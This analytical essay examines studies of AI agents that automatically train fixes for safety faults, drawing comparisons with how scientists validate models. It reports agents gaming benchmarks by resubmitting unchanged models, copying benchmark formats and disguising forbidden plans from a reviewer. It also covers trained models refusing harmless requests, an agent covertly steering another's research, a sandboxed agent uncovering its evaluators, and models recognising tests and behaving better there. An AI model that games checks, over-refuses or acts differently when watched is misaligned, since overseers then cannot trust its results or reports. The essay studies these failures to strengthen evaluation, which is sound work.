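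The agents couldn't optimise for these audits in the main runs, and the researchers didn't use the audits to choose the winners. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every fault and at almost every conversation length. A model that had only learned a benchmark's format would be unlikely to improve in scenarios an auditor had just made up, so much of the change in behaviour is probably real.

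The percentages in the table are a poor guide to how much better a model will behave in conversation. On prompt injection, the winning method lowered the three-turn audit rating from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the distance to a perfect 1 and close to the 79% it achieved on the benchmarks. On deception, the winner closed 82% of the benchmark gap, but its audit rating fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the distance. The two scales aren't interchangeable, since the audit rating reflects only the single worst moment, but two faults with nearly equal benchmark results still had very different audit results.

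Chen and colleagues also audited weaker methods from the leaderboards for these two faults. On deception, a method from the middle of the ranking was rated 5.4 in the audit, slightly better than the winner but within the noise. A method near the bottom had a positive benchmark score but an audit rating of 8.1, significantly worse than no training. On prompt injection, too, most of the improvement had appeared by the middle of the ranking.

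They suggest that there may have been nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, that such small models may be unable to behave much better, or that returns may be diminishing steadily. Luck could also explain part of it, because some of the winner's lead in a long search comes from noise. Four methods per fault are too few to tell these explanations apart.

Benchmark scores did not match audit results in two reruns where agents could train a method only if a language model judged it surprising enough. In the sycophancy rerun, the best method beat the original winner on the benchmarks but did worse in the audits, where it was barely better than the untrained model. The power-seeking rerun produced a method that matched the original on the benchmarks but was much safer in the audits.

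### What agents find when they have one benchmark

Chen and colleagues tested whether using several benchmarks mattered by running a team of agents against a single prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark. On a third, it closed −11.9%, meaning it made the model worse.

A larger test on jailbreaks gave a similar result. Three teams of eight agents proposed 1,188 methods in total, with each team optimising for a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69% of the gap on HarmBench, 24% on JailbreakBench and 79% on StrongREJECT. When the researchers tested each team's best method on three refusal measures that the team hadn't optimised for, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

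These gains are large and repeatable, but scores on other tests named after the same fault barely changed. If the scores reflected a general tendency to resist jailbreaks, a gain on one benchmark should have carried over to the others. Either the agents improved something else, or each benchmark measures its own narrow kind of resistance.

In the jailbreak experiment, some of the measured improvement came from models refusing harmless requests as well as harmful ones. A model that refuses everything never helps with a harmful request, so the researchers also checked whether the trained models still answered harmless ones. On HarmBench, methods that failed this check had closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for those that passed. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95% and 43%. One trained model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, while passing required at least 58%.

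The same trade-off appeared when the researchers replaced the benchmarks with Petri and had twelve agents spend a week working on ten safety problems at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The best submission that passed every check scored 21.6. The best rejected submission scored 48.0 and did better on nine of the ten problems, but failed only because it refused too much. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed for this reason. A second run on a 72-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

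The 48.0 result might still be useful. The judge rated that model's excessive refusal at 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with almost exactly 1 for the untrained model. Some companies might accept a little more refusal in return for much less deception and flattery. Whether the best result is 21.6 or 48.0 depends on how much refusal one will tolerate.

### What the capability check can miss

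Training that makes a model safer can also make it less capable. To check for this, the evaluator gave each trained model 300 questions from MMLU (academic knowledge), 200 problems from GSM8K (arithmetic) and 200 prompts from IFEval (following instructions such as a word limit). A method failed only if the 95% confidence interval for one of its scores lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

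Requiring only that the two models' confidence intervals overlap is lenient. For scores around 70% on 200 questions, each model's margin of error is more than 6 points, so the intervals can overlap until the drop is about 13 points. Chen and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points and acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

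Instruction-following scores fell in all ten reported models. They fell by 9.5 to 12 points in the models for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination. A standard test for the difference between two scores would detect a drop of 9 or 10 points at this sample size, so most of these drops would probably be statistically significant. The fall across all ten models is stronger evidence, because the chance of it would be 1 in 1,024 if training had no effect on instruction-following and the runs were independent. The reward-hacking winner also lost 10 points on arithmetic.

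Agents have an incentive to go as far as a check allows. A more aggressive method that gains safety points but loses 10 points of instruction-following beats a gentler method that loses none. In the 72-billion-parameter run, the winner stayed within the limit on excessive refusal by 0.001.

A loss of ability can also look like a gain in safety. The power-seeking runs used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based adventure games in which a model can gain power by harmful means. According to *Pressure Reveals Character*, earlier researchers found that scores on this benchmark fall as models become more capable, and took this as a sign that it measures something other than capability. But a model that has become worse at following instructions might also be worse at acquiring power. To rule this out, someone would have to check that the trained model still plays as well when power isn't at stake.

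Anthropic's public summary says Claude found fixes for all ten faults "without degrading capabilities", but the 10-point fall in instruction-following contradicts this. The later version of the paper says, more accurately, that the methods "largely" preserve general capability, though a company that relies on its assistant to follow detailed instructions might not accept that loss.

### The comparison with human researchers

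Chen and colleagues collected 30 proposals from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, covering seven of the faults. Each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal, and the study's team implemented it and trained with three random seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven faults, and a team of five agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

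Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents and people weren't compared under equal conditions. The agents saw a score after every attempt, and their result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, whereas the people never saw a score and couldn't revise their proposals. The geometric mean adds to the people's disadvantage, because a single benchmark without improvement reduces the whole proposal's score to zero, and its author had no chance to find the problem. On three of the seven faults, no human proposal both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

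One of Anthropic's charts makes the difference between agents and people look larger than a comparison of their best results does. On deception, the chart shows 85% for agents and 20% for people, but the agents' figure averages the final results of several long searches, while the human figure averages six untested proposals. The best agent method in the main run closed 82% of the gap, and the best human proposal closed 68%.

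The leading ideas on deception were also much alike. Both involved training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it does without pressure. The agent's version added pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so that the model couldn't succeed by contradicting everything it read. This is a sensible way to protect construct validity.

In a separate experiment, 30 runs that began with a human proposal did about as well as 30 that didn't. Agents may therefore need little guidance once someone has supplied good benchmarks. The people in this study had no part in choosing the benchmarks, so the comparison doesn't measure whether people or agents would choose them better.

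### Cheating that the monitor caught

After the runs, an AI monitor read the agents' full records, including their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed anything suspicious and confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In 10 it had built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in 8 it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, and none became a reported result.

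The ten cases of format-copying are the most relevant to construct validity, because a model can learn what a test looks like without changing how it behaves elsewhere. An agent can also copy a benchmark's format unintentionally, since its idea of a typical flattering conversation may come from papers that describe the benchmark. The monitor looks for deliberate rule-breaking, so it would probably not flag unintentional copying.

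The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intention to cheat in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

### Training a commercial model

Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and the score came from Petri audits of all ten faults. The checks rejected methods that significantly worsened any fault, increased needless refusals or made the model more likely to notice that it was being tested. The agent tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8.

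This is good evidence that an agent can find a small set of examples that greatly changes how a large commercial model behaves in this kind of audit. It also counters the objection that such methods work only on tiny models.

Petri was an independent check in the main runs, but here the agent was trying to raise its Petri score, so the 65% has the same weakness as a benchmark score that an agent has spent 60 hours raising. The released model's 72% came from training with much broader aims. Anthropic gives political bias as an example of a problem that the study didn't measure. The closeness of the two scores therefore doesn't show that the agent nearly matched Anthropic's alignment training.

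For the same reason, Anthropic's statement that the solution was "roughly 15,000 times more efficient" than its production procedure isn't very informative. If the ratio refers to training examples, production used about 36 million, and many of them presumably served purposes the audit doesn't cover. Anthropic could test the stronger claim by comparing the two models on safety problems the agent never worked on.

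### Who decides whether a fix works

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* warned that agents' errors could go unnoticed where people have to judge the work. Chen and colleagues first published their study on Anthropic's blog, where they replied that in their case "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works".

Fixed benchmarks have some advantages over human review. The researchers set them before the search began and applied them to every method in the same way. A program computes the scores, so an agent can't raise them by writing a better paper, and anyone with the code can repeat the test. Human reviewers would get tired reading 1,601 write-ups, and persuasive writing would mislead some of them.

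The benchmark shows only whether a score went up. People decided to define deception as lying under pressure, to treat 25 examples as enough to approve a benchmark, and to accept a 10-point loss of instruction-following. Those decisions can be wrong. Some benchmarks also use a language model to grade the answers, and it can make mistakes too.

Making these decisions in advance still leaves room for human error, and it can make an error more harmful. A reviewer's misjudgment affects one paper, while a flaw in a benchmark affects every method the agents submit. Because the agents keep whatever scores best, a long search is likely to find the flaw. The single-benchmark experiments showed how quickly that can happen.

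The later version drops the phrase about fallible humans. It says instead that fixes are evaluated by tests chosen in advance rather than by people's open-ended judgment, which correctly describes the procedure. It also describes the human proposals as "one-shot". The title has changed from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

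The new title claims less, and the evidence supports it better. "Well-characterized" limits the claim to faults that people already know how to measure, at least roughly. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, so agents have nothing to optimise. For those faults, someone first has to work out what the bad behaviour is and how to recognise it.

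## Agreement inside the sandbox without agreement with the world

When a fault has no benchmark yet, AI agents could help build one. One agent might write the test questions, another play the user who objects, and a third grade the answers, while the research agents look for a fix. If the fault were flattery and all the agents ran on models from one family, they might agree that flattery had fallen only because they shared a mistaken idea of what it looks like.

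Earth scientists have argued about this kind of agreement for decades, because they often model things they can't fully observe, such as water moving through deep rock.

### What a good fit can't prove

In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argued that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. They used "verify" to mean establishing that the model is true, which is far more than checking that a computer calculated correctly. Governments were using such models to predict how radioactive material would behave in proposed waste sites, and the researchers thought the word "verify" misled the public.

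Their argument starts from the difference between closed and open systems. In a closed system, such as arithmetic, the definitions fix everything that could affect the answer. A groundwater model is open because its builders need to know how easily water passes through the rock across a whole region, but can measure this only where someone has drilled. Drilling enough holes to measure it everywhere could change the rock. Oreskes later listed three ways a model can be open in *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*. Its builders may have left out something that matters, its equations may describe the process only roughly, or its input values may be wrong.

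Any comparison with observations tests all these assumptions together, so the Duhem problem arises here too. Copernicus's theory that the earth orbits the sun implied that the stars should appear to shift during the year. Astronomers looked for this shift and found none, so many rejected the theory. Oreskes explains that they had wrongly assumed the stars were fairly close.

A successful comparison is even harder to interpret, because different models can fit the same data, a problem called non-uniqueness. In a simple underground reservoir, for example, the water level depends roughly on the ratio of how much rain soaks in to how easily the rock lets water through. If a modeller doubles both, the predicted well levels stay the same, but the water in the model carries any contaminant away twice as fast. A modeller can't tell from the well levels alone which model is right, and the difference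 is crucial for a waste site.

Inferring that a model is true because its predictions came true is a logical fallacy called affirming the consequent. "If it rains, she will stay at home" doesn't imply that it is raining whenever she is at home. *Models in the Geosciences* (Bokulich and Oreskes, 2017) describes the 19th-century geologist Alphonse Favre, who put layers of clay on a stretched sheet of rubber and then released the rubber. The clay buckled into shapes like those of real mountains, and Favre took this as support for the theory that mountains form because the whole earth is shrinking. Geologists later abandoned that theory for plate tectonics, in which moving plates can also crumple rock.

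Oreskes and colleagues conclude that observations can only partially confirm a model. Observations that match the model make it more probable, especially if they are numerous and varied, but there may always be another model that fits them equally well. They recommend describing how well a model performs instead of calling it "validated".

The weights, data and code in a research agent's sandbox are all on record, so someone can check almost any claim about what happened in the run. Those records are not enough to check a claim about how an assistant will treat its users, because that also depends on the users, who were never in the sandbox.

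### Replies from people who validate models

Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, replied that validation requires only that a model meet requirements set in advance for a stated use and context, as Sargent also held, and has nothing to do with establishing truth. Rykiel would call a fish population model validated for setting quotas if it met a requirement to predict next year's catch to within 10%, even if it was wrong about why the population changes. Rykiel cites Hal Caswell's observation that the same model can pass as a predictor and fail as a theory. If the context changes, the modellers have to test the model again. If it fails, the earlier validation still holds for the original context but doesn't extend to the new one.

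Oreskes and colleagues had already objected to a proposal of this kind. Some scientists working on a nuclear waste site in Nevada had suggested that a model need only be good enough to show compliance with federal regulations. That assumes the regulations themselves are adequate. Modellers can also relax a standard they cannot meet, and then somebody has to decide whether the looser standard is still acceptable.

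Rykiel is right that limited trust in models can be justified. Oreskes and colleagues admit that their argument rules out verifying any scientific hypothesis, so it can't be a special reason to distrust models. If a fishery model's predictions have been within 10% in nineteen years out of twenty, it would be odd to reject it because another model might fit the same record. But Rykiel's kind of validation works best with a record of outcomes in the relevant context. Nobody has such a record for a waste site's next ten thousand years. A company has one for its current assistant but not for an AI model it hasn't released, and it may be tempted to use sandbox results instead.

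### How results come to agree without being true

Tuning, or adjusting a model until its output matches the data, is one way to get a model that agrees with its data but not with the world. Hydrologists sometimes hold back part of their data to check the tuned model. Oreskes and colleagues point out that the model usually fails this check at first and that the modellers then adjust it again, which turns the check into more tuning. They call the result "forced empirical adequacy". They also cite a review of five groundwater models that scientists revisited years later. None had predicted the future accurately, in several cases because the modellers had tuned them on records too short to show how much conditions could vary.

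The same thing could happen to an AI judge. Suppose a team notices that its judge and its auditor disagree about 20% of the conversations, and rewrites the judge's instructions until they disagree about only 2%. The team might then report 98% agreement as evidence that both are accurate. But they would agree just as often if the auditor had been wrong and the new instructions had made the judge repeat its mistakes.

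Errors can also cancel. Bokulich and Oreskes describe building a small physical model of a river. Fine sand is the obvious substitute for gravel at that scale, but its grains stick together, unlike gravel. Modellers may compensate with a different liquid or bed material, which makes the model less like the river in one respect so that it behaves more like the river overall. This can work well, but only if they know what they are compensating for.

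Finally, a check may share an assumption with the thing it checks. Many models of how water reacts with rock assume that the minerals have reached chemical balance with the water, although many rocks show signs that they haven't. Two such models, written by different people in different programming languages, could agree closely about a rock that hasn't reached balance and both be wrong. Their agreement would be good evidence against a programming error, but it wouldn't help establish whether the minerals had reached balance.

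### Techniques that vouch for themselves

The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that mutual adjustment is normal in good laboratory science. He argued in 1992 that theories, instruments and methods of analysis develop together until they fit one another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* explains. Scientists build devices that produce certain effects, interpret the effects with theories suited to those devices, and tend to count an effect as real only when a theory can interpret it. Hacking called such a science "self-vindicating" and used the idea to explain why mature laboratory sciences are so stable. He didn't think their stability showed that they were true, even when they worked outside the laboratory.

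Eric Winsberg applied the idea to simulation. Programmers who simulate shock waves, for instance, may treat a fluid as far thicker than it is, because a real shock is too thin for the computer's grid. Fluid theory doesn't justify this technique, and there may be little data on the case at hand. Winsberg argues that such techniques gain credibility over a long history of use, as microscopes did.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on simulation expresses doubt that a technique can earn trust simply by doing what it does. It also cites John Symons and Ramón Alvarado's argument that trust in experts and their methods doesn't automatically extend to the instruments they build. The rules of arithmetic are sound, but people don't assume from this that a particular person is good at arithmetic.

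Winsberg's view survives this objection if the technique's history includes successes confirmed by evidence that the technique didn't produce. A method for simulating shocks gains credibility when its results match laboratory measurements or help engineers build something that works. A language model that grades other models could earn trust in the same way, by matching the judgments of people who had read the same conversations. But if researchers had used it in a hundred studies and compared it only with other language models, it would have hardly any successes of this kind, even if it had agreed with those models many times.

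### Climate models that ran too hot

Climate scientists recently had to decide what to do with models that looked excellent but were probably wrong about equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. About a fifth of the models in CMIP6, the round of modelling for the 2021 report of the UN climate panel (IPCC), put the figure at 5°C or more, according to climate scientist Zeke Hausfather in Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem*. The IPCC judged that the figure was probably between 2.5°C and 4°C.

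*When is a model inadequate for a purpose?*, a 2022 conference paper, notes that these models represented physical processes in sophisticated ways and did well on a range of tests, and that their developers thought them at least as good as earlier models.

A model can match past temperatures and still project too much warming because people have been heating and cooling the planet at the same time. Greenhouse gases trap heat, while aerosols, tiny particles that come largely from burning fuel, reflect sunlight. Very roughly,

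warming = sensitivity × (greenhouse heating − aerosol cooling)

Scientists know greenhouse heating fairly well but aerosol cooling much less well. Suppose greenhouse heating so far is 3 units and the real warming is 1°C. Model A has a sensitivity of 0.5°C per unit and an aerosol cooling of 1 unit, which gives 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1°C. Model B has a sensitivity of 0.8°C per unit and an aerosol cooling of 1.75 units, which also gives 0.8 × (3 − 1.75) = 1°C. If greenhouse heating then doubles and cleaner fuels remove the aerosols, model A projects 3°C of warming and model B projects 4.8°C.

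The first version of E3SM, a model from the US Department of Energy, was much like model B. It had a sensitivity to doubled carbon dioxide of about 5.3°C and strong aerosol cooling, and its total warming since the 19th century was close to the real figure. But the model stayed too cool for much of the late 20th century and then warmed too fast, which you couldn't tell by comparing only the totals.

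Several of the hot models were also related. E3SM began as a copy of the code for CESM, and both E3SM and the second version of CESM had sensitivities above 5°C. UKESM1 has an existing model, HadGEM3, at its core, and both were above 5°C. Someone who counted these as four independent results would have overestimated the support for a high figure. Shared code doesn't prove that the shared parts caused the high sensitivity, but it means both models in each pair can contain the same mistake.

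Climate scientists had usually given every model equal weight, a practice called "model democracy". According to BloombergQuint's *Why Are Some Climate Models Running Red Hot?*, the IPCC ended this practice in its 2021 report and gave the hot models less emphasis. Lange (2022) explains in *Too Hot To Be True?* that the panel relied on observed temperatures and evidence from ancient climates. For instance, CESM's second version simulated the last ice age as more than 11°C colder than the pre-industrial climate, while geological evidence suggests it was around 6°C colder.

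The panel then published its own "assessed warming" instead of a simple average of the models. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models* explains that this left a gap, because people who study local floods or heatwaves need a model's daily weather, which a global average can't provide. Some researchers kept using every model. Climate Foresight mentions a study that projected a mass extinction in the oceans after 18°C of warming by 2300. *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in *Nature* with Hausfather as lead author, urged other researchers to weight models as the IPCC had. Another solution is to look at what a model shows at 2°C of warming, whenever it gets there, instead of what it shows for 2080, and a hot model can still be useful for that.

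*When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* treats this as an example of judging models by their adequacy for a purpose, since scientists gave some models less weight, or none, for future warming but not for certain other variables. But if scientists had rejected the hot models only because their results disagreed with decades of earlier estimates, they would have been forcing agreement again, this time by choosing among models instead of tuning one. The ice-age evidence is more convincing because it came from the ground and not from other climate models.

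### One model family and one forum

In Chen and colleagues' ten-fault study, Claude models ran the research agents, invented the Petri scenarios and graded the results. In the commercial trial, the model being trained was also a Claude model. The public benchmarks, several of which came from other research groups, gave the main runs some protection against this overlap. A project whose agents also wrote the benchmarks would lose that protection.

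Suppose all the models in a family classify a polite hedge as standing firm. A user insists that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the trained model replies, "You may well be right, although my information suggests Canberra." The agent that wrote the training data used replies like this as good examples. The simulated user accepts the hedge and changes the subject, and the judge finds no flattery. A real user may read the same reply as a concession and write "Sydney" on a form, even though every program worked as intended and no agent lied.

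A second copy of the same model can still catch slips that the first would have recognised as mistakes if it had checked, such as a script that skips half the training examples. It is much less likely to object to a definition that both copies take for granted. Changing the judge can greatly affect the verdicts, as when Claude passed twice as many of the agent-written papers as GPT-6 Astra had.

A team might try to solve this problem by making its sandbox more realistic, with longer conversations and more detailed users. Oreskes describes a "complexity paradox" in which each addition makes a model look more convincing but also makes it harder to tell whether a test of the model means anything. If the same family of AI models writes the new material, it also adds more of that family's assumptions.

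A shared forum is another way agents can come to share the same errors. *Inter-Agent Influence*, published in November 2026, tested how far one research agent could steer another in a small replica of Wen and colleagues' weak-to-strong study. In some runs, one of the two agents had a hidden instruction to persuade the other to pursue an unproductive line of research. A language model read the second agent's whole session and the forum, and rated from 0 to 1 how far that agent's direction had moved towards the persuader's. A rating of 0.5 or more counted as a change of direction.

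The hidden instruction raised the rate of such changes by 21 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant in 12 of the 23 pairings of models, and the instruction did not significantly reduce the rate in any pairing. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to persuade another copy of itself, the rate rose by more than 62 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had a large effect on at least one other model, whereas GPT-5.4 had little effect on any model, so the effect seems to have depended most on which model was persuading, rather than on whether it was persuading a copy of itself.

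The experiment measured changes of direction rather than false beliefs, and the persuader was trying to mislead. It also involved only two agents at a time, and a fairly weak model, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the ratings. Still, an honest agent that has misread its own results can write an equally persuasive post, and its readers would have even less reason to be suspicious.

Another part of the study shows how a guess can become an accepted fact. One agent submitted code with a security flaw, and a second decided whether to approve it. The first agent often made claims about how the code would run in practice, such as which internet traffic would reach it, though it had no way of knowing. In many of the approvals, the reviewer repeated these claims as facts. On a research forum, the next agent to read the reviewer's comment would see two agents apparently confirming a claim neither had checked.

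### Why repeating the run doesn't help

A team might respond by running the whole project again. If ten runs all find that the method reduces flattery, the result probably isn't due to luck or to one agent's mistake. This reproducibility is valuable, and many agents' results lack it. But all ten runs would use the same judge, which would misclassify hedged answers as firm every time. A kitchen scale that reads 50 grams too heavy will also give the same answer ten times, and model B would project 4.8°C however often someone ran it.

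Separate runs can agree because their agents took the same shortcut. Two runs at Arcadia Impact, which used different Claude models, both ended with the agent resubmitting nearly identical text in the hope of a lucky score. Agents with similar training and the same incentives will often find the same shortcut, and a reader who sees only the final results may mistake this for independent confirmation.

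### Evidence from outside the system

The sociologist Harry Collins thought experimenters face a similar circle. They trust a result if it comes from a good instrument, and they call an instrument good if it gives correct results. His main example was Joseph Weber, a physicist who claimed to have detected gravitational waves when six other experiments found none. Collins thought physicists settled the dispute by negotiation because evidence alone couldn't settle it.

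*Experiment in Physics* disagrees, for good reasons. Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their own detectors and detected them, whereas Weber's analysis missed such pulses. The critics also applied Weber's analysis to their own recordings and still found no gravitational waves.

A safety team can test its judge in the same way. People could write fifty conversations in which an assistant gives in, some openly and some with a polite hedge, and mix them with the judge's usual ones. If the judge catches the open concessions but misses the hedged ones, the team has found the flaw. Collins would answer that an artificial signal may differ from a real one. That objection would be reasonable, because the team can plant hedged concessions only if someone has thought of hedging.

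It also helps to use instruments that go wrong in different ways. Hacking argued that if two microscopes that work on different physical principles show the same pattern of dots, the pattern is almost certainly real. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, each has its own sources of error, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if both produced the same false image. A judge model from another AI company provides a weaker check than a second microscope, because companies train their models on much of the same text. Human judges differ far more from language models, but they like being agreed with and so may overlook flattery.

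The best sign is success on data that no part of the system produced, as with the ice-age evidence. For flattery, this could be a few hundred real conversations in which a user wrongly disputed an answer. The team could give those disputes to the trained and untrained models, then have people read the replies without knowing which model wrote them and say what answer they would take away from each. If the trained model does better on this test too, the agents' agreement deserves much more trust. If it doesn't, and the team rewrites the judge's instructions until the judge's grades match people's, the next check will need new conversations because these have been used for tuning.

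## When the model under study can tell that it is being tested

A few hundred real disputes make a better flattery test than anything the agents could invent, but the safety team still has to assume that the model answers them as it would answer a customer. A language model has read a great deal about AI benchmarks and may have trained on some of them. If it has learned to keep its position when a question looks like part of a benchmark and to give in otherwise, it will pass any test that looks like a benchmark, however large the test is and however carefully people grade the answers.

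Researchers call the ability to recognise a test evaluation awareness. They contrast tests with deployment, when people use the model for their own purposes.

### Human subjects

Psychologists have long had a similar problem with human subjects. In the 1920s, researchers at the Hawthorne Works, a factory near Chicago, varied the lighting to see how it affected output. According to later textbooks, output rose whatever they did to the lights, because the workers knew they were being watched. The economists Steven Levitt and John List eventually recovered the data and didn't find that pattern, although they saw hints of a weaker effect.

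In 1962, the psychologist Martin Orne described his search for a task that people would refuse to do. He had them add up sheets of numbers, tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start on the next, but they kept going for hours. They knew they were in an experiment, and many continued because they wrongly guessed that it was a test of endurance.

A model's guess about the purpose of a test may matter in the same way. A model has a reason to behave well if it thinks someone is judging its conduct, but it may see no harm in behaving badly if it thinks nothing in its environment is real.

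AI researchers have some advantages over Orne. They can restart a model from the same point hundreds of times with one sentence changed, and if they have its weights, they can alter its internal activity. But a cover story stops working sooner with models than with people, because the next model may learn from a published description of the test.

### The argument in three premises

1. A test supports a conclusion about deployment only if the model behaves the same way in both.
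2. Capable models can often tell a test from deployment.
3. A model that can tell may behave differently.

If all three are true, a good result from a capable model may reveal little about how it treats its users.

The requirement of identical behaviour is too strict. If a model flattered people exactly half as often in tests as in use, a team that knew this could double the test figure to get the rate in use. Some findings don't even require knowing how behaviour differs between the two. For example, a model that carries out a difficult attack in a test has shown that it can, whatever it believed at the time. A failed attack is weaker evidence that the model can't do it, because the model may have underperformed on purpose.

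A test can still be valid when the model suspects it is being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) point out that if people give a model the same tasks in deployment as in the test, those tasks should arouse about as much suspicion in both, and the test will still represent deployment. The test becomes misleading when the model notices a difference between the two settings and acts on it. But a team can't measure that difference without observing deployment, which is often what it hoped to avoid by running the test.

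### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which were which. It measured success by AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than its predecessors.

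A 2025 study by Needham and colleagues had already found that models scored up to 0.83 at detecting tests overall, and up to 0.95 on tasks where the model acts as an agent. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, these models were nearly as good as people at detecting tests but tended to suspect them too often.

This accuracy wouldn't let a model hide bad behaviour completely. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests, mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests, and misbehaves whenever it thinks a conversation is real. It will misbehave in 20% of tests and 80% of real conversations. Researchers would notice the problem but estimate its rate at a quarter of the true figure. A more cautious model, which misbehaved only when it was almost certain it wasn't being tested, might never misbehave in a test. Souly and colleagues list this as a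 limitation of their work.

The scores also come from asking models directly whether they are being tested. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit, reasoning that a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so spontaneously. The question itself may make the model suspect a test, and a set of questions that works well for one model can work badly for another. The source of the real conversations matters too. All the models tended to rate sessions written by Claude as more like real use than sessions written by GPT or Gemini, and the identity of the writing model accounted for about 11% of the variation in their ratings. Some apparent test recognition may therefore be a response to writing style.

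Researchers can instead count how often a model says, unprompted, that it may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from doing this in 20% of cases to 80% during training. This count misses any awareness the model doesn't put into words. Failure First's analysis of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview lists a figure of about 29% for unspoken awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models, and these separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 for every model. But what the models represented internally didn't always match what they said or did. These results support the claim that models can tell when they are being tested. They don't show whether this affects the models' behavior, because a classifier can find information that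 a model never uses.

### Two experiments at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* Staff cut off the agent's outside network access, except for its connection to the language models it ran on, and told it to learn as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred a staff member's full name and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Staff tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information.

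The agent also concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. The experiment shows that clues that reveal a test are hard to remove, but not that agents usually look for them, because this one was told to investigate. Removing everything may not help, since few real workplaces are empty and an agent can take emptiness as a sign of a test.

Souly and colleagues instead tried to make a simulation that looked normal. They started from records of the institute's staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. A language model summarised the task in each record, and the researchers reran those tasks in a simulator built on Petri, in which another model played the user and produced the results of every command. In the same simulator, they also ran invented tasks that gave a model working in an AI company the chance to sabotage safety research.

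This design distinguishes suspicion caused by the simulated environment from suspicion caused by the tasks. The environment must be the cause if models can tell the real records from the same tasks in the simulator, and the tasks must be the cause if models can pick out only the sabotage scenarios.

The simulated environment was fairly convincing. When shown a real session and a simulated one side by side, most of the Claude models tested did worse than chance at picking the simulated one, and the best was right 62% of the time. Scoring below chance can mean that the simulation looked more natural to the model than the real session did. But all the models could distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real sessions. Their explanations often mentioned that the scenarios were sensitive and high-stakes, unlike most of the staff's everyday programming.

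A model's ability to recognise a test is harder to fix than a clumsy simulation. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* reports no research sabotage by any of the models tested, which is encouraging, but the models could recognise the scenarios in which they behaved well. The real sessions used for comparison also came from one organisation and one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a simulator that passes the comparison could still produce sessions unlike the work of a bank or a hospital.

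### Suppressing the recognition

Researchers can test whether recognising an evaluation changes a model's behaviour by trying to remove that recognition and observing what the model does. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, did this with small open models. They rewrote prompts to remove signs of a test and altered the models' internal activity to weaken the representation of being tested. On 200 prompts that had triggered strong awareness of being tested, the two changes together flipped the model's behaviour about 71% of the time, more than either change alone.

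Li and colleagues cite several other experiments, including some by Anthropic on its own models, in which altering internal activity related to test awareness changed behaviour relevant to safety. These experiments are the best evidence that recognising a test can change behaviour, because the researchers intervened on that recognition instead of only observing that suspicious models also behaved well. The 71% is not an estimate for ordinary prompts, because Singh and Chaudhary chose prompts where awareness was high. Altering internal activity may also disturb the model's judgement about the task along with its belief about the test, so a random alteration of equal strength makes a useful comparison.

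Singh and Chaudhary also found that the smaller models relied mainly on a prompt's format, while larger ones often reasoned from its content. A small model trained with the flattery method might therefore learn to stand firm only when a question is in benchmark format, and removing the format would reveal this. A large commercial assistant trained on the same data might recognise a test from its content, and removing the format would not reveal that.

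### The July incident and its replay

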